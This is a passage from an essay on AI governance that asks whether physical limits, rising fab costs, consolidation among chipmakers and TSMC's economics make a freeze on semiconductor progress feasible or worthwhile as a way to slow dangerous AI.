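The largest gains might come from searching for new devices. Physicists can use simulations to predict from first principles how a proposed transistor will behave, but designers want to start with the behaviour they need and find a transistor that provides it. Trying millions of designs in a full simulation would take too long. Mamaluy and colleagues propose training a machine-learning model on a limited number of simulations, using it to search quickly, and then checking the best candidates with the full simulation. So far they have demonstrated only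 the simulations, one of which correctly predicted how well a new kind of junction conducts before anyone had measured it. They describe the complete system as a research programme.

Manufacturing research is harder to speed up than design research, because engineers have to process real wafers and find out why chips fail. Extreme ultraviolet light took nearly two decades to get from the roadmap into volume production, and better calculations would have shortened only part of that.

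If AI nonetheless doubled the pace of efficiency gains, chips would reach the limit in seven to nine years instead of 15 to 18. Physical limits would end progress sooner, but AI developers would have much better chips in the meantime. For anyone who wants time to prepare for dangerous AI, that is worse than reaching the same limit slowly.

### Compared with a rule

A physical limit has advantages over a treaty as a way to stop chip progress. It needs no inspectors, and nobody can evade it by building a secret fab or withdrawing from an agreement. Unlike a freeze, it also leaves no postponed improvements that could arrive all at once later.

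The main drawback of relying on physical limits is that nobody chooses the level at which chip progress stops. A ten-week run on 160 H100s would break the MIRI agreement's training limit. On chips at the physical limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the same run would draw about half a kilowatt instead of 110, less than many kitchen appliances, and the electricity would cost around $100. By the time chips reached that limit, inspectors could no longer find such a run by its power use.

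The limit is on efficiency, so it doesn't stop the price of computing from falling either. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips never became more efficient, cheaper hardware could therefore cut the total cost of using one about 11-fold.

A natural limit also affects the leading chip designers first. Once they can't improve their chips any further, rivals can catch up, and the best possible chips become ordinary products. This would spread dangerous capabilities to more people. A chip-performance freeze would also let rivals catch up, but at a performance level that governments had chosen.

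A physical limit on each chip also doesn't restrict how many chips someone can use. A 100-megawatt data centre with Rubin chips could do 10^24 sixteen-bit operations, the agreement's ceiling for a training run, in under two hours at full speed. With chips at the physical limit, it could do them in about 34 seconds. A larger data centre would need less time with either kind of chip, so only a cap on the number of chips, or on what people do with them, would limit the largest training runs.

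Chips might still stop improving well before the 2040s, probably because further progress had become too expensive. Smaller features, for example, take more light to print, which raises the cost. A stall caused by cost would be less reliable than a physical limit because it would depend on what buyers will pay. If AI became profitable enough to cover the cost, companies could start shrinking transistors again, and no rule would stop them.

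## Do rising fab costs make a freeze easier to impose?

Only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, have reached the 2 nm generation of chips, compared with about twenty that made chips at 130 nm. Governments that want to freeze chip progress therefore have fewer companies to regulate. But the number fell because chipmakers had to build a more expensive fab for every new node. A freeze would remove that pressure and let others catch up. AI has also made leading-edge chips much more profitable, which gives the companies that make them more reason to resist a freeze.

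### The argument from expensive fabs

The case comes from *Slowing Moore's Law*, gwern's 2012 essay, later updated with newer figures. The essay is mainly about delaying brain emulation, the running of a simulated brain on a computer, but its economic argument applies to any AI that needs a lot of computing power:

1. Faster chips depend on a succession of more advanced fabs.
2. Each generation of fab costs more than the last.
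3. Only companies that sell huge numbers of chips can recover the cost, so few remain.
4. Governments can regulate a few large companies more easily than many small ones.

gwern argues that economies of scale are too strong for regulation to push chipmaking into smaller, scattered plants. Equipment accounts for most of the cost of running a fab. Labour makes up less than 10% in fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, so low wages give a newcomer little advantage. Manufacturers also get better with practice. In the 1940s, the builders of an early computer at Princeton found that a cheap, mass-produced vacuum tube was often more reliable than expensive tubes sold for their long life. Small fabs would probably make worse chips at higher prices, which would also slow progress.

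The essay also compares chips with nuclear weapons, which have spread to far fewer countries than people expected in 1945. Countries that built them mostly produced designs far cruder than the American and Russian ones. A country defying a chip freeze would have a harder task, because it would have to keep improving on the best existing fabs. A 2003 paper on national security that gwern quotes argued against even a US government fab, because it would be expensive and unlikely to keep up for more than a generation or two without the commercial industry.

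The comparison is imperfect because a chip freeze would require the leading countries to restrain themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, so they benefited from enforcing it against others.

gwern doubted that they would agree, and thought China especially unlikely to join because its government depends on economic growth. Companies that owned such expensive fabs would also be powerful enough to defeat an agreement. Berglas, who had earlier proposed a ban on faster chips, later concluded that restricting hardware would not work.

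### Rock's law and its exceptions

Rock's law describes the rise in fab costs. It is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, who noted that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled every four years. Some versions cover whole fabs and put the doubling time at three years.

The law failed around 2000. It implied that a fab would cost $5 billion by the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003, but a market research firm put the cost at about $2 billion in both periods. Fabs had become more productive, processing 40 to 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s.

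The table compares estimates collected by gwern with what Rock's law would predict from the 1998 figure. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Estimated cost of an advanced fab | Rock's law, starting from 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2003 | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2012 | over $9.3 billion | $17 billion |
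| 2017 (for 5 nm) | $14–18 billion | $40 billion |
| 2028 (planned) | over $32 billion | $270 billion |

Fab costs rose quickly again after 2003, doubling about every four years until 2012, as Rock's law predicts. From 2012 to 2028 they double only about every nine years. These rates are rough, because a "fab" can mean one building or a site with several. One estimate put a TSMC fab planned for 2015 at $26 billion, and using that figure would make the later rise much smaller.

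Several forecasters expected these costs to end Moore's law. One analyst predicted that from 2014 the newest tools would be too expensive for volume production. Rupp and Selberherr, whose 2011 model gwern quotes, assumed that a fab could never cost more than a fixed share of the world's annual output. Once fab costs reached that share, they could grow only as fast as the world economy, and transistor counts would grow more slowly too. The slowdown would start in 2015 if the limit were 0.01%, and in about 2025 if it were 0.03%.

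World output is now somewhat above $110 trillion a year, so 0.03% is about $35 billion, close to the estimate for TSMC's 2028 fab. Density growth has slowed by about the time the model predicted. But TSMC could afford a more expensive fab, because it now spends almost twice that $35 billion every year.

### What TSMC spends

In October 2025, TSMC expected to spend $40 billion to $42 billion that year on fabs and equipment, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Its 2026 budget started at $52 billion to $56 billion. TSMC raised it in July 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). About 70 to 80% of that is for advanced processes. TSMC left the budget unchanged in October, and 张 reports that analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

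TSMC's revenue has grown almost as fast as its capital spending. The company's latest forecast implies sales of roughly $176 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Capital spending would then be about 35% of revenue, compared with about 34% in 2025.

A new fab has become easier for TSMC to afford. The $9.3 billion fab of 2012 cost about eight months of the company's 2010 sales. At its 2026 level of sales, a $32 billion fab would cost a little over two months' worth.

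TSMC's smaller rivals have had a harder time. GlobalFoundries had a quarter of TSMC's revenue in 2010. In 2017 its chief executive estimated that a 7 nm fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, and the company stopped developing that node the next year. The newest process Tom's Hardware lists for GlobalFoundries is still 12 nm. High fab costs have therefore reduced the number of leading chipmakers, but making the most advanced chips has remained profitable for TSMC.

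### How many makers remain

gwern cites two counts of chipmakers, one from a 2012 engineering talk and the other from the *Financial Times*. The last row adds the companies that have reached the 2 nm generation.

| Node | Chipmakers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 20 | engineering talk |
| 90 nm | 14 | *Financial Times* |
| 45 nm | 9 | *Financial Times* |
| 22/20 nm | 5 | engineering talk |
| 2 nm class | 3 | TSMC, Samsung and Intel |

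TSMC made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, so production is much more concentrated than it would be if three companies shared it evenly.

Consolidation may also slow progress without any rule, because companies with fewer rivals have less reason to cut prices. gwern finds a possible example in hard drives. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive production. The storage company Backblaze was paying 4 cents per gigabyte just before the floods and didn't get back to that price for two years. Its cost per gigabyte then fell more slowly than before, by 26% in the two years to January 2017, compared with 45% in the two years to January 2011.

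By then, mergers had reduced the industry from scores of manufacturers to three. That might explain the slower fall, but buyers were also moving from desktop computers to tablets, and Backblaze wondered whether customers had less need for bigger drives. The case still shows that an interrupted technology may never return to its old trend. If the same were true of chips, a temporary freeze would have a lasting effect.

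### Eighteen times as many researchers

New nodes also take more research than they used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Bloom and colleagues didn't count individual researchers. They added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, and divided it by the average wage of highly skilled workers. They then compared the result with the pace of Moore's law:

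*rate of progress = research effort × research productivity*

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the rate of chip progress as constant, so an 18-fold rise in research effort means that research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

The estimated increase in research depends on which research counts. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to processors, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the relevant share. Their industry-wide estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that mostly reflects Intel's growth from a company that did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. If the early data miss some companies that later disappeared, the true increase is smaller. If Moore's law had already slowed by 2014, research productivity fell more than they calculated.

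An 18-fold increase over 43 years means that each doubling of density took about 14% more research than the one before. If research budgets had stopped growing while Moore's law was still at full speed, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last, and density would have grown about 14-fold in ten years instead of 32-fold. Governments could therefore slow chip progress considerably without banning anything, for example by withdrawing research subsidies, which gwern lists among the milder options.

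A treaty that restricts research itself, as the MIRI agreement could, would have fewer leading companies to watch, but those companies employ far more people. MIRI estimates that the relevant hardware companies have about a million employees.

### If AI spending levels off

If chip progress depends on growing budgets, it might slow without a ban once AI companies stop spending more each year. A discussion of this possibility on the forum LessWrong in 2025 and 2026 began with *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), which argued that spending can't keep growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

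Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year. If budgets for these systems stopped growing, their computing power would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a quarter of the current pace.

A commenter questioned whether the 1.4-fold improvement would continue. Nvidia and other chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales levelled off, research spending would too. The commenter thought hardware gains might then fall to nearly zero.

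Nesov accepted that this could happen but was reluctant to predict it, because price-performance had improved for decades even though people could rarely say in advance what would drive the next gain. Chip research also takes years to pay off, so the spending boom of the 2020s might produce better chips in the 2030s. Another participant expected price-performance to keep improving 1.4-fold a year until 2045, through denser transistors, better designs, lower manufacturing costs and a one-time cut in Nvidia's margins. The first commenter replied that density growth also depended on rising investment, but conceded that mobile phone sales might fund enough research to sustain it.

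Bloom's figures suggest that expecting growth to fall to nearly zero is too pessimistic. In the earlier calculation, after ten years of flat research budgets, density was still growing more than half as fast as before. Progress would nearly stop only if research spending fell sharply.

Sales of phone chips could prevent such a fall, at least at TSMC. They made up 22% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $35 billion a year. If they earn the company's average gross margin, roughly $24 billion is left after production costs. TSMC's operating expenses, which include all its research, are about $12.5 billion a year. Phone chips alone could therefore pay for research at its current level, but not for fabs on the present scale.

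Spending may level off before investors lose interest, because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a large data centre takes one to three years, and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five. Investors who want to see results before they commit more money have to wait longer each time. On past trends, an AI company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects these delays to push that back to around 2035.

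So far there is little sign of a plateau. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, although he doesn't rule out a dip. He also discounts customers' forecasts of how many chips they will need: "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

A plateau would be a poor substitute for a freeze because it would probably come at the wrong time. AI companies would cut back if their systems disappointed customers, but such systems are also less likely to be dangerous. If AI became powerful enough to transform the economy, investment in chip research would surge just when a freeze would matter most.

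### Followers would catch up

The number of leading chipmakers has fallen because the leading edge keeps moving. Under a node freeze, a company that reached the most advanced permitted node would not have to pay for the next one to keep up, so the number of companies able to make chips at that node would probably rise.

TSMC says that developing a new node, building the fabs and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. A rival five years behind will stay five years behind if it moves at the same pace. If TSMC had to stop, the rival would catch up in five years. It might catch up sooner, because it could hire experienced engineers and buy equipment the industry already understood.

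TSMC's own history includes a precedent. When it opened in 1987 to make chips designed by other companies, established chipmakers dismissed such foundries for lagging in technology, according to SVM's *Foundry Wars Begin*.

Several companies could be next:

- **Intel and Samsung** already have 2 nm-class processes, and a freeze would give them more time to raise their yields.
- **Rapidus**, a Japanese start-up with heavy government funding, has aimed to begin volume production of 2 nm chips in 2027.
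- **SMIC** is held at about the 7 nm level by export controls. A freeze alone wouldn't help it catch up, but China might demand access to the best printing machines as a condition of joining.
- **Terafab**, a fab project of Elon Musk's, would be a newcomer. It may not become a rival, since 张 reports that TSMC is discussing whether it could use the plant's capacity and insists on running any factory they share.

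Not all of these companies will succeed. Wei says there are "no shortcuts" in the business and that customers choose a chipmaker for a long partnership, not for convenience. But he has a commercial interest in persuading customers not to switch, and governments may keep supporting a struggling chipmaker for national security reasons.

Controls can also push a country to develop its own suppliers. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review predicts that restrictions on China will hold it back in the short term but make it less dependent on Western technology later. A Chinese industry with its own equipment suppliers would be much harder for other countries to regulate.

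More chipmakers would weaken a freeze, because each company at the permitted limit would need only one more advance to break it, and inspectors would have more fabs to visit. Still, even ten companies would be a small number to regulate. A long freeze might also get easier to maintain, because much of the knowledge needed to develop a new node comes from practice, and engineers who stopped doing that work for twenty years would gradually lose it.

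### More profit and more politics

When gwern first published the essay in 2012, people doubted that new fabs would pay for themselves. AI has largely ended that doubt. In October 2025, TSMC (2025) expected a gross margin of 59 to 61% for the following quarter. Its margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit in the third quarter was 69% higher than a year earlier.

New nodes aren't immediately more profitable than old ones. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes a slight fall in TSMC's margin that quarter to growing shipments of 2 nm chips. TSMC expects these chips to take three to four percentage points off its margin in the second half of the year. A node freeze would spare the company such costs, but it would also remove the lead that lets TSMC charge so much. TSMC would probably accept a few years of lower margins on each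 new node to avoid competing with several equally advanced rivals.

Governments have more at stake too. Communications of the ACM quoted a warning that TSMC had "a vast amount of the world's advanced foundry capacity" in three fabs in Taiwan. The United States responded to such concerns with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $52.7 billion for manufacturing, research and training, though Congress hasn't funded all of it. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. The most recent $100 billion of that will pay for packaging plants and fabs at 2 nm and below, so a node freeze at 3 nm would ban the chips those fabs are meant to make.

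TSMC is also building or planning fabs in Japan and Germany and is considering Texas. Wei says the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide. Counting companies therefore makes chipmaking look more concentrated than it is. A freeze would need the cooperation of every country with a leading-edge fab, and governments are paying to increase the number of such countries.

The political effect depends on the kind of freeze. A node freeze at 2 nm would let TSMC sell as many chips as it could make and keep expanding for years, while a chip-output freeze would stop that expansion almost at once. After a year of 44% sales growth, TSMC, its customers and its host governments would have far more to lose from a chip-output freeze than they would have in 2012.

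### When a cheap freeze is worth having

Even if governments could impose a freeze easily, that might be because it asked little of them and achieved little. A simple formula shows the problem:

*net benefit = progress blocked × (safety gained − income lost, per unit of progress) − cost of running the agreement*

If chip progress slows to a quarter of its former rate, a freeze blocks a quarter as much progress, and the safety gained and income lost shrink in proportion. The cost of negotiating the agreement and inspecting fabs doesn't shrink, so a freeze that was barely worthwhile before the slowdown no longer is. On this reasoning, the slowdown makes it easier to get governments to sign, even though they have less to gain from a freeze.

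That symmetry no longer holds if the parties expect different rates of progress. Suppose one government expects new nodes to keep adding 10% a year to what a chip of fixed size and power can do, so that a ten-year node freeze would forgo a 2.6-fold improvement. Another fears that stacked transistors or AI researchers will restore the old pace of Moore's law after five years, so it expects the same freeze to block a ninefold improvement. Both might sign, because the first expects to give up little and the second wants to prevent a much larger gain.

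If both expect progress to speed up, the freeze looks more costly to them but also more useful. Acting early would still have an advantage, because companies would have spent less on the technology it would ban. Customers are already designing chips for TSMC's A14 process, so a ban on A14 would waste years of investment. Lead times are five to seven years, so large-scale spending has barely begun on nodes due after about 2032. A ban on those nodes would be much easier to accept now than in 2030, and it would be valuable if one of them turned out to be a large step.

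Blocking even a small improvement in chips may also make a large difference to safety. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $1.1 million and many groups can spend $1 million. If chips did 10% more computation per dollar, all of those groups could afford the run at once. The same improvement a few years earlier, when the run cost far more, would have made little difference. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie, so this is hard to use as an argument for freezing chips at any particular level.

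Finally, a freeze would hurt the leader more than the followers. A country whose chipmakers are behind can keep improving until they reach the limit, so a freeze may not affect it for several years, while the leader has to stop immediately and loses its advantage as others catch up. Taiwan and the United States could therefore have a lot to lose even from a freeze that only prevented small gains, because they would lose their lead over China.
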